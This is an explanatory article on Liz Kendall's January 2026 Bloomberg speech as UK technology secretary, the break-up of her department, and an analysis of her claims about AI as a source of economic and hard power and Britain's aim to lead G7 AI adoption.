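# Liz Kendall's first AI speech as UK technology secretary, 28 January 2026

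## The speech, the minister and the plan behind it

On 28 January 2026 Liz Kendall, then the UK's Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology, gave her first speech on artificial intelligence (AI). She spoke at the London offices of Bloomberg, the financial news and data company, under the title "Winning for Britain on AI". She argued that AI now drives both economic power and hard power, meaning a state's ability to coerce others. She said Britain could not outbuild the United States or China, so it should try to win at using AI. She conceded that some jobs would go, and she announced four measures, three of them about work and skills. Less than six months later she had left office and a new prime minister was breaking up her department.

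### Kendall and her department

Kendall has been the Labour MP for Leicester West since 2010. She stood for the party leadership in 2015 and came last of four candidates, one of whom was Andy Burnham, who later became prime minister. When Labour won the 2024 election, Keir Starmer made her Secretary of State for Work and Pensions, a post she held from 5 July 2024 to 5 September 2025, according to her government biography, *The Rt Hon Liz Kendall MP*. She tried to turn a department that mainly paid benefits into one that got people into jobs, but had to water down her main benefits bill after Labour backbenchers objected. Computing's *Liz Kendall takes over science and technology brief* reports that the deputy prime minister, Angela Rayner, resigned, and that in the reshuffle Starmer moved the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, to the business department and replaced him with Kendall.

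Rishi Sunak, the Conservative prime minister, set up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) in February 2023 to make the UK a "science and technology superpower by 2030". Dunlop quotes this aim in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, a comment for the Institute for Government, a think tank. DSIT oversaw public research funding, telecoms, online safety and AI policy. After the 2024 election, Labour added the Government Digital Service, which runs the state's online services, and the Incubator for AI, which builds AI tools for officials. Computer Weekly's *Will digital government recover from DSIT breakup?* describes this as a drive to make DSIT the "digital centre of government". When Kendall spoke at Bloomberg, she was therefore responsible for AI policy, much of the public money for AI research and a good part of the government's own use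 of AI.

### The AI Opportunities Action Plan

The speech marked a year since the publication of the AI Opportunities Action Plan in January 2025. Kyle had asked Matt Clifford, a technology investor, in July 2024 to work out how Britain could gain from AI. Clifford's plan made 50 recommendations, and the Starmer government promised to act on all of them. The first group covered foundations: computing power, data, skilled people and regulation. The second covered the use of AI in public services and private firms, and the last and shortest called for Britain to have AI companies of its own. Much of what Kendall reported came from the plan, including the AI Growth Zones (areas where the government helps data centres to get planning permission and electricity), a twentyfold increase in public computing power, the National Data Library and a state unit to back British AI firms.

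### The speech in order

The government published the text the same day, under the title *Liz Kendall's speech at Bloomberg* (2026). It gives no guest list, but the audience seems to have been from business. Kendall told her listeners that they did not need her to explain AI's opportunities, addressed start-up founders directly, and remarked that she was in the heart of the financial district. She opened with AI's benefits, citing faster treatment for stroke patients in the National Health Service and AI tutors for disadvantaged children in Leicester. She then listed Britain's strengths, including its universities and the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced AI models for dangerous capabilities. Turning to the Action Plan, she said the government had delivered three quarters of the promised actions. She went through the Growth Zones, a supercomputer for Edinburgh,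 new access to public data, tax changes meant to keep growing companies in Britain, and the Sovereign AI Unit, a team with £500 million to invest in and support UK AI firms.

About halfway through, Kendall turned from the government's record to her argument about AI. Some people had told her that Britain should be pleased to rank third in the world on AI. She disagreed, though she also ruled out competing with the US or China on the number or size of data centres. She said the race to win was on adoption, the use of AI by businesses, public services and workers. She drew a comparison with Olympic funding. Britain won one gold medal in 1996, then gave the most money to its best sports and won 29 golds in 2012. She also drew on history, her own subject, to argue that the countries that gained most from past technologies were those that adopted them most widely, not always those that invented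 them. She then set out the Future of Work Unit and the training programme in a passage on jobs, and closed by calling optimism a more valuable commodity than capital or computing power.

The official text has two gaps, each marked "[political content removed]". Civil servants publish ministers' speeches on the government's website at public expense and have a duty of impartiality, so they replace party-political passages with this note. One cut comes near the beginning, just after Kendall promised to "win for Britain and the British people". The other is in the passage on jobs, after she said that change was inevitable but its consequences were not. Both times the text resumes with a promise to help people through change. Judging only from where the cuts fall, the missing lines probably set Labour against parties or past governments that, in her view, had left people to cope alone. Some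 political criticism remains in the published text. Near the end, Kendall criticises people "on both the Right and Left of politics" who say Britain is broken, without naming a party.

### New announcements and old ones

Most of the programmes in the speech were already public. Kendall presented four things as new that day:

- The Sovereign AI Unit would be a standalone team with "maximum autonomy". The government had announced the unit, its budget and its chair, James Wise of the venture capital firm Balderton Capital, before the speech. The news was how freely it would be able to act.
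- A Future of Work Unit inside DSIT would study AI's effect on the labour market and coordinate the response of several departments. The CBI, which represents employers, and the TUC, the federation of trade unions, had agreed to join its expert panel.
- The target for training workers in AI skills by 2030 rose from 7.5 million to 10 million.
- TechLocal, a scheme to help people, and women in particular, into entry-level technology jobs, would get £27 million.

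Of these, only the Future of Work Unit was entirely new. The training target expanded one that Starmer had set in June 2025 in the announcement *PM launches national skills drive*, which also put £187 million into a national skills programme, TechFirst. Kendall introduced TechLocal as a new programme, and BABL AI's *UK Launches Free AI Training Drive to Upskill 10 Million Workers* describes its £27 million as new funding. But the same article also places TechLocal within TechFirst, so some or all of the money may have come from the sum announced seven months earlier. According to IntelliNews' *UK government launches free AI training to upskill 10mn workers by 2030*, TechLocal was to help employers fill or create up to 1,000 technology jobs, a small number beside the training target of 10 million workers.

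The tax measures for start-ups came from the previous autumn's Budget. The government had proposed the AI Growth Lab in October 2025 to let firms try AI products under supervision where current rules would hinder them. Kendall also said she wanted to make Britain the fastest adopter of AI in the G7, the group of seven large advanced economies, but she did not say how success would be measured.

### How the press covered it

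The government's press release, headlined *Free AI training for all*, put the training first, and several outlets did the same. *AI skills push aims to equip 10m workers by 2030* (Eichler, 2026), published by LocalGov, a news site for council staff, opened with the free courses and the local government employees who could take them. IntelliNews also led with the courses, and mentioned in its headline that the launch came just before a visit to China.

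The Guardian led on job losses, which the release had not put in its headline. The regulatory news service MLex led on the number of completed actions in *UK AI Opportunities Action Plan three-quarters complete, tech minister says* (2026). MLex reported that it was unclear whether the government's count included actions assigned to regulators, such as building up their expertise in AI.

### Kendall's departure and the end of DSIT

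Burnham replaced Starmer as prime minister on 20 July 2026, and Kendall left government the same day. The official list, *Ministerial Appointments* (2026), includes her among the ministers who left, along with Kyle and the science minister, Lord Vallance. Young (2026), in *Liz Kendall exits government as her tech department faces the axe*, credits her with the Sovereign AI fund, a £1.1 billion plan for AI chips and a ban on social media for under-16s. In her parting statement, she called for "greater leverage and sovereign control" over AI. In January she had also wanted sovereign capability, chiefly in fields such as defence and healthcare, but had put AI adoption first.

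Burnham then divided DSIT among three departments. The government's fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes*, sets out the main moves, and City AM's *‘Phenomenal waste of time’* reports where the Sovereign AI fund went.

| New home | What it took over from DSIT |
|---|---|
| Cabinet Office | AI strategy, AI adoption in the public sector, the AI Security Institute |
| Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST) | Science and research funding, support for innovative firms, the Sovereign AI fund |
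| Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) | The Government Digital Service, telecoms, online safety |

A new AI Taskforce at the centre of government was to drive overall strategy. The Institute of Directors' *After DSIT where does UK tech policy go from here* reports that Vallance was its chair and that Skills England, which works on AI skills, stayed in the Department for Work and Pensions. Different ministers were now responsible for the programmes Kendall had presented together at Bloomberg.

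The government's reason was that technology is part of everything the state does. Baroness Anderson, a minister, told the House of Lords that science and technology should not be "an isolated issue". But people familiar with the discussions told City AM that the idea began inside the Cabinet Office. Ben Johnson, a former DSIT adviser, told the paper that officials there had resented losing their digital teams to DSIT in 2024.

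Dunlop thought the break-up was a mistake. She wrote that such reorganisations can cost hundreds of millions of pounds and that DSIT had only just recovered from the last one. She doubted that a move to the centre of government would speed up the public sector's use of AI, because the Government Digital Service had once struggled to drive digital change from the Cabinet Office. But she conceded that DSIT had at first lacked clout with other departments, a weakness the move is supposed to fix. She objected more firmly to the split itself, because the Incubator for AI went with the Government Digital Service to DCMS, so the minister responsible for AI adoption in government would not control the team that builds the tools.

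Markson (2026) reported on 6 August, in *Committee chair seeks answers on DSIT breakup*, that Dame Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons committee on science and technology, had written to all three departments about the handover. Newspapers had printed a list of which teams were going where, but ministers had still not confirmed it. Onwurah saw merit in spreading technology policy across government but feared that important issues would be given lower priority.

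The AI brief went to Kanishka Narayan, the MP for the Vale of Glamorgan, who had been Kendall's junior minister for AI and online safety. Burnham made him Minister for Artificial Intelligence, jointly in the Cabinet Office and BIST, with the right to attend cabinet. Stanciuc's *Kanishka Narayan becomes the UK's first cabinet-level AI minister* (2026) reported that he was the first AI minister to do so. He ranked below Kendall, who had been a full cabinet member with her own department. Dom Hallas of the Startup Coalition, a lobby group for young technology firms, told City AM that abolishing DSIT was "clearly a bad thing", and that if anyone in cabinet could make up for it, Narayan could. He was still in the post on 3 December 2026, when the Cabinet Office's *British AI innovators team up with leading Indian tech firms* (2026) announced his visit to India to promote trials of British AI tools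 in Indian companies.

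## The claim that AI is the engine of economic and hard power

Near the start of the Bloomberg speech, Kendall said that AI was "now the engine of economic power and of hard power". She gave no evidence for this there, but the rest of her strategy depends on it. Set out as premises and conclusions, it runs roughly like this:

1. AI now decides how rich and how militarily strong a country can be.
2. Countries already use the technology against each other. Semiconductors have "literally become bargaining chips", and some states weaponise the AI supply chain.
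3. Britain ranks third in AI, behind the US and China, and should not try to beat them at building data centres.
4. It should therefore put public money where it already has an edge, and try to win on adoption. Kendall named life sciences, financial services, defence, robotics and clean energy.
5. Because AI is too important to leave entirely to other countries, Britain also needs its own capability, especially in defence, financial services and healthcare.

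Conclusions 4 and 5 rest on different halves of the claim. A bank gains from a good AI model whoever made it, so adoption may be enough for economic power. But a country that runs its banks and hospitals on foreign models gives foreign governments something to threaten it with. Faster adoption could therefore make Britain both richer and more exposed to such threats. Kendall mostly emphasised adoption in January, but by April she was talking much more about control.

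### How much power AI gives

The day after the speech, Kendall called AI "a key driver of economic strength and hard power" in her foreword to DSIT's progress report, *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026). This claim is weaker than "the engine" and easier to defend.

British growth figures from later in the year support the economic part of the claim. The economy grew by 0.4% in the second quarter of 2026, and the information and communications sector accounted for almost half of that growth, according to BNN Bloomberg's *AI boom is starting to show in UK economy’s performance* (2026). Output in computer programming and consultancy, the category that would include AI companies, rose by 3.7% in three months. In the third quarter the economy grew by 0.7%, its fastest pace in over two years. The Office for National Statistics named AI and cloud firms among the drivers, according to Young's *UK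 economy grows 0.7 per cent in third quarter* (2026).

These categories also contain plenty of ordinary software work, and there is no official figure yet for AI's share. ONS's *Measuring artificial intelligence in the UK economy using a thematic account* sets out a plan to produce one. Some of the growth also came from buying computers. An economist at the bank Berenberg told Reuters that building computing power for AI seemed to have raised business investment. Kendall thought Britain should not try to outbuild the US or China in this kind of construction.

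Forecasts have come down too. In November 2026 Narayan, the AI minister, wrote that an estimate that AI would boost the economy by £400 billion had come from a report that Google commissioned. Stan reported in *UK AI growth figure of £400bn came from a Google report* (2026) that the government now expects £120 billion by 2030, which is less than a third of the earlier figure.

Kendall said little in January about the military half of her claim. Her best evidence came in April, when she cited Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic that could find previously unknown weaknesses in computer systems. The AI Security Institute had tested the model and confirmed this. This is good evidence that AI matters for attacking and defending networks, but it does not show that AI has become *the* engine of military strength, which also depends on weapons, soldiers and allies.

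### The figures for British strength

Kendall's investment figure is the best supported of those she gave to show that Britain was well placed. She said that British AI start-ups raised £6 billion in 2025, up 80% on 2024. The infographic version of *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026) gives the underlying figures as £2.6 billion in 2023, £3.3 billion in 2024 and £6.0 billion in 2025. Business Weekly's *British tech bounceback* reports a record $7.9 billion for 2025, which is about the same amount.

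Estimates of total technology funding vary widely by source. Greenberg's *UK VC Investment Rebounds in 2025* reports that HSBC Innovation Banking and the data firm Dealroom found that UK start-ups of all kinds raised $23.6 billion in 2025, up 35%. UKTN's *UK tech funding totals £11.7 billion in 2025* (2025) reports that another data firm, Tracxn, counted £11.7 billion, down 9%. A single deal can also move the totals. Nscale, which builds data centres, raised £818 million in one round, which would be about a seventh of Kendall's £6 billion if her department counted Nscale as an AI firm.

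Kendall also said that AI had grown 23 times faster than the economy "last year". The likely source is Perspective Economics' *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2024* (2025), which DSIT commissioned. The consultancy estimated that the AI sector's gross value added (the value of its output minus the cost of its inputs) rose by 103% between 2023 and 2024, compared with 4.6% for the whole economy, a ratio of just over 22. If this is the source, the growth took place in 2024, whereas "last year" in a January 2026 speech means 2025.

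The revenue figures also depend on what counts as an AI company. Perspective Economics separated "dedicated" firms, whose main business is AI, from "diversified" ones that sell AI among other things. For diversified firms, it used web data to estimate the share of employees who worked on AI, and counted the same share of revenue as AI revenue. Revenue at dedicated firms rose by only 9%, and diversified firms accounted for 96% of the sector's revenue growth. The consultancy acknowledged that some of that growth came from firms relabelling their software or data analysis as "AI".

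Estimated revenue at the 2,116 companies in the data since 2022 rose by 68% in two years. That is far faster than the economy grew, but only about half the growth rate of the whole sector, which kept gaining new companies.

An earlier version of the comparison made AI's growth look much stronger. Computer Weekly's *UK AI sector balloons by 85% to 5,800 companies* reported in September 2025 that the junior minister Feryal Clark, in her foreword to the study, said AI had grown 150 times faster than the economy since 2022. Ulster University's catalogue entry for the *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2024* still has that sentence, but the foreword on the government's website no longer does. The AI sector's estimated output roughly tripled over those two years, so a multiple of 150 implies that the whole economy grew by about 1.5%. That figure appears to be adjusted for inflation, while the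 AI figure probably wasn't.

The $1 trillion figure for the "tech ecosystem" is, if anything, out of date, since Greenberg gives $1.3 trillion. But it covers the combined value of all kinds of technology companies, so it is weak evidence about AI. The AI sector's estimated output in 2024 was £11.8 billion.

Kendall did not say who ranked Britain third. The best-known ranking to do so is the Global AI Vibrancy Tool, which Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) compiles from measures such as research, investment and policy. Stanford HAI's *Global AI Power Rankings* put Britain third in the tool's 2024 edition. By the time Kendall spoke, a newer edition had placed it fifth, behind India and South Korea. Daily Excelsior's *India ranks 3rd in Stanford University Global AI Vibrancy tool* reported that the newer edition also ranked Britain sixth for 2023, so a change of method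 may explain part of the fall.

Britain does come third on some narrower measures, such as venture capital for "deep tech" (companies built on new science or engineering), where the Royal Academy of Engineering's *State of UK Deep Tech 2025* (2025) counts $43.7 billion since 2019. But Britain's distance from the top matters more than its exact place. Outlook Business' *India Ranks Third Globally in Most Vibrant AI Hub* gives scores of 78.60 for the US, 36.95 for China and 16.64 for Britain. This gap supports Kendall's view that Britain should not try to match the leaders at everything, but it also makes "third" a poor description of where Britain stood.

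### The Olympic comparison

Kendall used the British Olympic team as her model for how a middling competitor could win. The team rose from 36th in the medal table in 1996, when it won one gold, to second in 2016. She gave much of the credit to National Lottery money and to what she called a "no compromise" approach, which favoured the strongest sports. Money surely helped, though Britain won its 29 golds in 2012 at a home Games. She said that "if we want gold-medal AI", Britain should likewise be strategic and back its winners.

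Ministers funding AI have a harder job than Olympic funders, who know years ahead which events will take place and can judge from the medal table whether their money worked. AI has no agreed events. Stanford's ranking is perhaps the closest thing to a medal table, but Britain can move several places in it when the researchers revise their method.

Before the speech, the House of Commons science committee had asked Kendall how her department would measure success, including global leadership in AI. Kendall (2025) replied in a letter of 18 December that results in science and technology were often indirect and could take decades to appear. She listed indicators such as business research spending, investment flows and the use of AI in government. For life sciences she named specific measures, including stock market listings and companies worth more than £10 billion, but she gave no comparable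 target for AI.

The number of medals is also fixed, while most gains from AI are not. A British cyclist can't win a gold medal that goes to a French one, but a French hospital can use AI to read scans faster without making a British hospital worse off. The comparison fits better where countries compete for the same thing, such as advanced chips, leading researchers or the head offices of large companies.

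Kendall's list of strengths included defence, but the Royal Academy of Engineering's *UK top European deep tech hub and startup champion* found that Britain had received 3% of the world's defence technology funding since 2020, below its 4.3% share for deep tech overall. German defence start-ups had raised $1.6 billion since 2024, against $435.7 million in Britain. These figures exclude Britain's big established arms manufacturers, but a strict "no compromise" funder would still hesitate to back British defence start-ups. The better reason to support them is the one in step 5, that a country needs some defence technology of its own whether or not it leads the world.

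The list of strengths also changed. In *Liz Kendall's speech to London Tech Week*, on 9 June, she repeated the Olympic comparison (mistakenly dating Atlanta to 1992) and gave life sciences, AI hardware and new approaches to foundation models as examples of real strengths. Foundation models are the large general-purpose systems on which other AI products run. Only life sciences had been on the January list, which mostly named industries that could use AI, while the two new entries are parts of the AI industry itself. Ministers may have good reasons for the change, but companies, like athletes, need backing that lasts for years.

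Kendall did not say what would happen to the sectors left out. Dropping a sport does the country limited harm. Basketball lost its elite funding in 2014 because UK Sport, the funding body, saw little chance of a medal. Retail, hospitality and construction are harder to drop because they employ millions of people, and dropping them would also be hard to reconcile with Kendall's historical case for wide adoption. Concentrating money on a few winners is a sensible way to build companies that can compete abroad, but it does much less to get AI into the rest of the economy. In January she wanted both and did not say how she would divide the money.

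### From adoption to control

On 28 April 2026, three months later, Kendall again called AI the engine of economic and hard power, but this time she gave reasons. In *Rebuilding Britain for the new world*, a speech at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence and security think tank, she argued that nations pull ahead when they master "the defining currency of their age". She said this was once the size of a navy, the spread of railways or the reach of power grids, and was now AI. She added that the abilities of AI models were doubling every four months instead of every eight.

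In January, Kendall used history to argue for adopting AI. Her examples in April were things countries had to build, and their closest equivalents today are data centres and chips. She did not withdraw her advice against trying to outbuild the US and China, but she announced a plan for British AI hardware and said it was defeatist to think the race in chips was lost.

Kendall said that five companies controlled 70% of the world's AI computing power, up from about 60% a year earlier. She did not name the companies or give a source, either in the speech or when she repeated the 70% figure in June. If the figure is right, describing AI as a race between countries is too simple, because a few companies hold much of the power. Britain can rent computing power from them, but only on terms that they and their governments will accept.

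Kendall's answer was to make Britain a "keystone" in the world's technology. The press release, *Britain must secure greater control and leverage over AI*, described the aim as doing "a few select things" so well that nobody could cut the country out. This applies the Olympic strategy to security. It is more realistic than self-sufficiency, but it works only if other countries have no easy substitute for what Britain does best and Britain is able to withhold it. Withholding it is harder when a foreign company owns the British firm, as Google owns DeepMind. Kendall had listed DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, among Britain's strengths in January.

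She also wanted closer work with "middle powers", countries that have strong technology of their own but cannot match the US or China. She cited existing agreements with Germany, France, Canada and Japan, and proposed that allies invest together in parts of the AI industry where they share an advantage. The only sum she gave for any of these agreements was £6 million, for a quantum computing project with Germany. Computer Weekly's *Liz Kendall talks up work with ‘middle power nations’ on sovereign tech* described the speech as an apparent shift away from American-led technology. Kendall denied that it weakened the relationship with the US, and said that stronger nations made better allies.

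Kendall also drew on the idea of a race in her reply to people who wanted to pause AI. She said a pause would leave the technology for other nations to exploit "to their advantage and our disadvantage". That is a fair objection to Britain pausing alone, but a weaker one to an international pause, because the other nations would stop too.

### Dependence on foreign technology

The hardest objection for Kendall to answer is that Britain cannot get much hard power from AI while other countries supply the models and chips. Some businesses that Perspective Economics interviewed for the AI sector study, particularly those working on advanced or sensitive uses, were concerned about relying on foreign cloud services and large language models. One interviewee, quoted in Computer Weekly, said that most of the company's data was stored with Amazon's cloud service or Google.

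The study also found that only 1% of British-based AI firms were developing or applying frontier models, the most capable AI systems, and 4% were involved in AI hardware, while 37% offered advice on using AI. Counting firms understates the importance of a giant such as Google DeepMind, but DeepMind is one of the foreign-owned companies that prompt the concern.

Funding raises a similar problem. In January Kendall said that British science and technology companies had received more venture capital than those of France, Germany and Switzerland combined, but much of this money comes from abroad. Perspective Economics listed Microsoft, Nvidia and SoftBank among the largest investors in British AI. Britain's own venture funds had a bad 2025, raising $3.7 billion from their backers against $5.1 billion for French funds, according to Dealroom. UK Private Capital's *VC fundraising in 2025* (2026)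 argues, however, that reports of the British funds' decline are exaggerated.

The Academy of Social Sciences' *The AI Action Plan and Britain's Narrowing Path for Sustained Growth*, a commentary on the plan's first year, made a broader criticism. It accepted that the government had been busy but argued that "activity is not achievement" and that government policies seemed increasingly cut off from the real economy.

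Kendall replied at RUSI that sovereignty did not mean trying to "go it alone". She said Britain would keep using the best technology and welcoming foreign investment, while reducing its dependence in the areas that mattered most. The businesses in the AI sector study largely agreed. They doubted that Britain could afford a fully independent AI industry, and recommended concentrating on its strengths and working with other countries.

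This is a good answer to anyone who thinks sovereignty requires Britain to make everything itself, but it does not settle how much dependence is too much. In January Kendall objected to depending "entirely" on other countries in defence, finance and healthcare, which would still allow a great deal of dependence. A hospital could buy its software from a British company and lose the service if an American firm withdrew the AI model the software relied on. Neither speech offered a test of whether Britain had enough control. For that, a minister would need to know which services would stop in such a case and how long it would take to replace them.

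Burnham's government has since moved further in the direction Kendall took in April. In August 2026 Reuters reported, in a story carried by BNN Bloomberg, that his team wanted more British ownership and "tech sovereignty", and was turning away from what it called the previous government's "U.S.-centric approach".

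## The aim to adopt AI faster than any other G7 country

Kendall drew on history to argue for adoption, treating AI as a general purpose technology, one that most of an economy can use and that leads to further inventions, as steam power and electricity did. She argued that the countries that adopted such technologies "the broadest and the deepest" gained the most from them and created demand for more innovation. She gave no examples and went straight on to the aim of making Britain the fastest adopter in the G7.

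### The argument from history

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, makes the scholarly version of this argument in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that a country's rise depends on how far a general purpose technology spreads through its ordinary industries over several decades, not on dominating the newest industries and taking the profits before its rivals catch up.

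In the late nineteenth century German firms led the world in synthetic dyes, but the United States became the leading industrial power because its manufacturers spread machine tools and interchangeable parts across many trades. A century later Japan led in memory chips and consumer electronics, but it never overtook the US, where computers spread through more of the economy. Ding attributes much of the difference to education, because the successful countries trained many ordinary engineers as well as a few outstanding scientists.

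The recent record fits this fairly well. *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) reports that output per hour rose by 88% in the US between 1995 and 2025, but only 30% in the 20 countries that use the euro. It cites earlier research that links the widening gap to American firms investing more in computers and software and using them better.

The main difficulty is separating the effect of adoption from everything else that makes a country rich. Britain invented much of the steam technology it used, and the US invented much of modern computing. Prosperous, well-run countries also adopt new technology more easily, so wide adoption may partly result from economic success. Bick and colleagues find that richer countries already use AI more. A handful of cases over 250 years can't establish whether adoption leads to prosperity or the reverse.

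AI may also move too fast for the comparison to hold. The technologies Ding studied took decades to spread, which gave countries that had not invented them time to catch up. Kendall told the same audience to expect "an Industrial Revolution in a decade". If she is right, the countries that build the best systems could pull far ahead while others are still learning to use the previous ones.

Kendall's choice can be justified even if Ding is wrong about great powers, because a country that can't outbuild the US or China still benefits from using AI well.

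### What "fastest" means

"Fastest adopting" could mean that a larger share of Britain's firms or workers use AI than anywhere else in the G7, or that the share is rising more quickly. *Free AI training for all*, the press release for the speech, describes the aim as making Britain both the "leading AI adopter in the G7" and the "fastest adopting" country. These targets differ, because AI use can grow quickly in a country and still be the lowest in the G7.

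Growth in AI adoption can be measured in percentage points or relative to the starting level. If the share of firms using AI rises from 10% to 20% in one country and from 40% to 50% in another, both have added ten percentage points, but the first has doubled its share and the second has increased it by a quarter.

Ministers repeated the aim without making it more precise. Rachel Reeves, then Chancellor of the Exchequer, adopted it in March 2026 for her Mais lecture, an annual speech to the City of London. The government's announcement, *UK will win AI race as Chancellor sets out economic ‘big choices’*, quotes her plan to "achieve the fastest AI adoption in the G7". In June, Kendall (2026), in *Liz Kendall's speech at AI Adoption Summit*, called the goal bold but "well within our grasp". Neither Kendall nor Reeves named a measure, a starting figure or a deadline on any of these occasions,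 which leaves ministers free to choose the most favourable statistic later.

### How many British businesses use AI

According to the January press release, only 1 in 6 British businesses used AI "as of mid-2025", and micro businesses, those with fewer than ten employees, were 45% less likely to use it than large ones. These figures come from two surveys with conflicting results.

The first is from DSIT's *AI Adoption Research* (2026). Researchers completed 3,500 telephone interviews with private businesses with at least five employees between 12 February and 2 May 2025, so "mid-2025" is a little late. 16% of firms used at least one AI technology, ranging from 14% of micro firms to 36% of large ones, and another 5% planned to start. Half of all the businesses did not think AI was relevant to them. The interviewers asked for the person in charge of technology, who may not know when colleagues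 use tools such as ChatGPT unofficially, and DSIT accepts that its survey misses such use.

The 45% is calculated from the Office for National Statistics (ONS) fortnightly business survey, according to a note at the foot of the press release. The survey found that 44.4% of large firms (250 or more employees) used AI, compared with 24.3% of micro firms. The difference of 20.1 percentage points is 45.3% of the rate for large firms.

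The sum is right, but the same calculation with DSIT's own figures of 36% and 14% would have made micro firms 61% less likely to use AI. The note also seems to conflict with the preceding sentence, because it puts AI use at 24.3% among the smallest firms, while that sentence gives an average of 16% for all firms.

If adoption grew steadily, timing explains roughly half of the gap between 25% and 16%. ONS's *Business insights and impact on the UK economy* (2026) put use at 25% of all businesses and 44% of large ones in late December 2025, which suggests that the press release drew on that round. The overall share had risen by 15 points since September 2023, or a little over half a point a month. At that pace, it would have been about 20% in spring 2025, when DSIT's researchers were making their calls.

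Differences in coverage do less to explain the gap between the DSIT and ONS figures. DSIT left out firms with fewer than five staff, which should have pushed its figure up, since small firms use AI less. The ONS leaves out finance, where AI use is high, but it also leaves out farming. The rest of the gap may come from which firms responded and what they counted as AI. Only 9% of the businesses that DSIT's researchers called completed an interview.

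The ONS found that 35% of businesses with ten or more employees used AI by the second half of June 2026, up from about 12% in September 2023. The share was 28% for micro businesses and 49% for large ones. By the press release's method, micro businesses were 43% less likely than large ones to use AI. This gap had barely narrowed since December, even though use had risen among both.

Other surveys give much higher numbers. *Major jump in tech adoption*, from ISER, a research institute at the University of Essex, reports that 54% of firms surveyed by the British Chambers of Commerce in 2026 said they were using AI, up from 35% the year before. The ONS also cites a survey of senior executives in which 71% of British firms reported using at least one AI technology. The ONS thinks executives count AI use anywhere in their company, while other surveys pick up direct use by particular teams or workers.

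| Survey | When | Which businesses | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSIT | February to May 2025 | 5 or more employees | 16% |
| ONS | December 2025 | All sizes | 25% |
| ONS | June 2026 | 10 or more employees | 35% |
| British Chambers of Commerce, reported by ISER | 2026 | Firms of various sizes, mostly small | 54% |
| Senior executives, reported by ONS | Published by mid-2026 | Firms whose executives took part | 71% |

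A minister could therefore truthfully say that a third of British businesses use AI, or that most do. Only repeated rounds of the same survey can measure progress, and the ONS series is the most useful because it goes back to 2023.

Kendall's historical argument was about how deeply technology is adopted as well as how widely, and the results on depth are weaker. The ONS calls adoption so far "relatively shallow". Businesses using AI used an average of 1.4 AI technologies in 2023 and 1.6 in 2026. Only 10% of the adopters with ten or more employees said they used AI extensively, or about 3.5% of all businesses of that size. In 15% of the adopting firms, more than half the staff used AI in their daily work. These questions were new in June, and large firms were often unsure how to answer them, so the figures are rough.

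Workers seem to have moved faster than their employers. In May and June 2026, 55% of working people in Great Britain told the ONS that they used AI for work or education. Some were presumably studying, and others may have been using free tools on their own initiative. An employer can gain a little from that, but American factory owners made large gains from electricity only after they had rearranged their buildings and machines around it.

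### Britain against the rest of the G7

The best international comparison comes from surveys of workers. Brookings' *Mind the gap* (2026), a summary of the paper by Bick and colleagues, reports that 43% of American workers used generative AI (which produces text, images or computer code) for their jobs in early 2026. The average for the six European countries surveyed was 32%. Britain had the highest share of the six, at 36%, and Italy the lowest, at 26%. According to the ONS, France and Germany were also below Britain.

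That puts Britain second, seven points behind the US, among the five G7 countries in the comparison, which does not include Canada or Japan. The survey of executives shows the same gap, with 78% of American firms using AI and 71% of British ones. Neither comparison shows which country was gaining users faster.

Official surveys of firms are harder to compare. In 2025, 7% of US businesses told the Census Bureau that they used AI to produce goods or services. A European Union survey put the same kind of use at 4%. But 20% of EU firms used at least one AI technology for some purpose, and until recently the American survey did not include that broader question. Britain's 35% is higher than the EU's 20%, but it is poor evidence that Britain is ahead because it comes from a later year and a different questionnaire.

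The US may already be benefiting from its lead. According to a Brookings paper, AI saves 2.3% of all working hours in the US and 1.4% in Europe, counting people who don't use it. In a 40-hour week, that is about 55 minutes in the US and 34 in Europe. These are workers' own estimates, but the paper's analysis of data from firms suggests gains of a similar size.

The reasons Americans use AI more matter to a government trying to catch up with them. Bick and colleagues attribute an important part of the gaps between countries to differences in their workers and firms. Brookings gives the largest role to management. People are much more likely to use AI where their employer encourages it and provides the tools. A government can subsidise software or run courses, but it has few ways of making managers take an interest.

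The most common reasons British firms gave for not adopting AI in DSIT's survey were that they saw no need for it and that they lacked the skills. In the June ONS survey, 41% of firms with ten or more employees reported no barriers, and those that did report barriers most often mentioned a lack of expertise. Few firms blamed regulation. This suggests that the training and advice in Kendall's plan were more likely to increase adoption than the part that relied on relaxing rules, including the AI Growth Lab.

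### The programmes to speed up adoption

BridgeAI was the main programme for businesses. Innovate UK, the state innovation agency, set it up in 2023 to help sectors that had been slow to take up AI, including construction, farming and transport. It offers firms guidance, funding and technical expertise. In January Kendall promised to expand it and to support "thousands of businesses" before the end of the Parliament. Firms say they lack this kind of help, but Britain has more than a million businesses with employees, so even 5,000 would be less than half of one per cent. BridgeAI could noticeably raise the national adoption rate only if other firms copied the ones it helped.

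Kendall also promised £5 million for each AI Growth Zone to help local businesses adopt AI. She named four zones in January, so the total would be £20 million. The idea is sensible because a data centre by itself brings few benefits to nearby firms, since a bakery in Culham can use an AI model just as easily if the computers are in Virginia.

For larger industries, she pointed to the Industrial Strategy, which covers eight priority sectors, including advanced manufacturing, financial services, defence and life sciences. At Bloomberg she said the government had launched it "in November last year", but it was published in June 2025. She later dated it correctly to "last summer" in her speech at the AI Adoption Summit.

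The government appointed an AI champion for each sector and published the champions' reports on the day of the summit, 8 June 2026. According to Kendall, the champions agreed that businesses needed AI tools they could trust and workers with the right skills, and that the benefits needed to reach beyond London and the South East. She promised to consider their proposals seriously, without committing to any of them.

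The eight priority sectors leave out most of those where AI use is lowest. In DSIT's survey, the share of firms that neither used AI nor planned to was 86% in retail and distribution, 88% in construction and in hotels and catering, and 90% in transport and storage. None of these is a priority sector, so the strategy leans towards supporting sectors expected to succeed rather than spreading AI use widely.

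### The £200 million package of June 2026

At the summit Kendall announced an "initial AI adoption package" of more than £200 million. It would bring BridgeAI's total funding to £100 million, expand the Tech Town programme, which Barnsley had pioneered, and match more master's students with British companies. The Nobel Prize-winning economist Simon Johnson would chair a new national prize for employers that adopted AI in ways that helped their workers.

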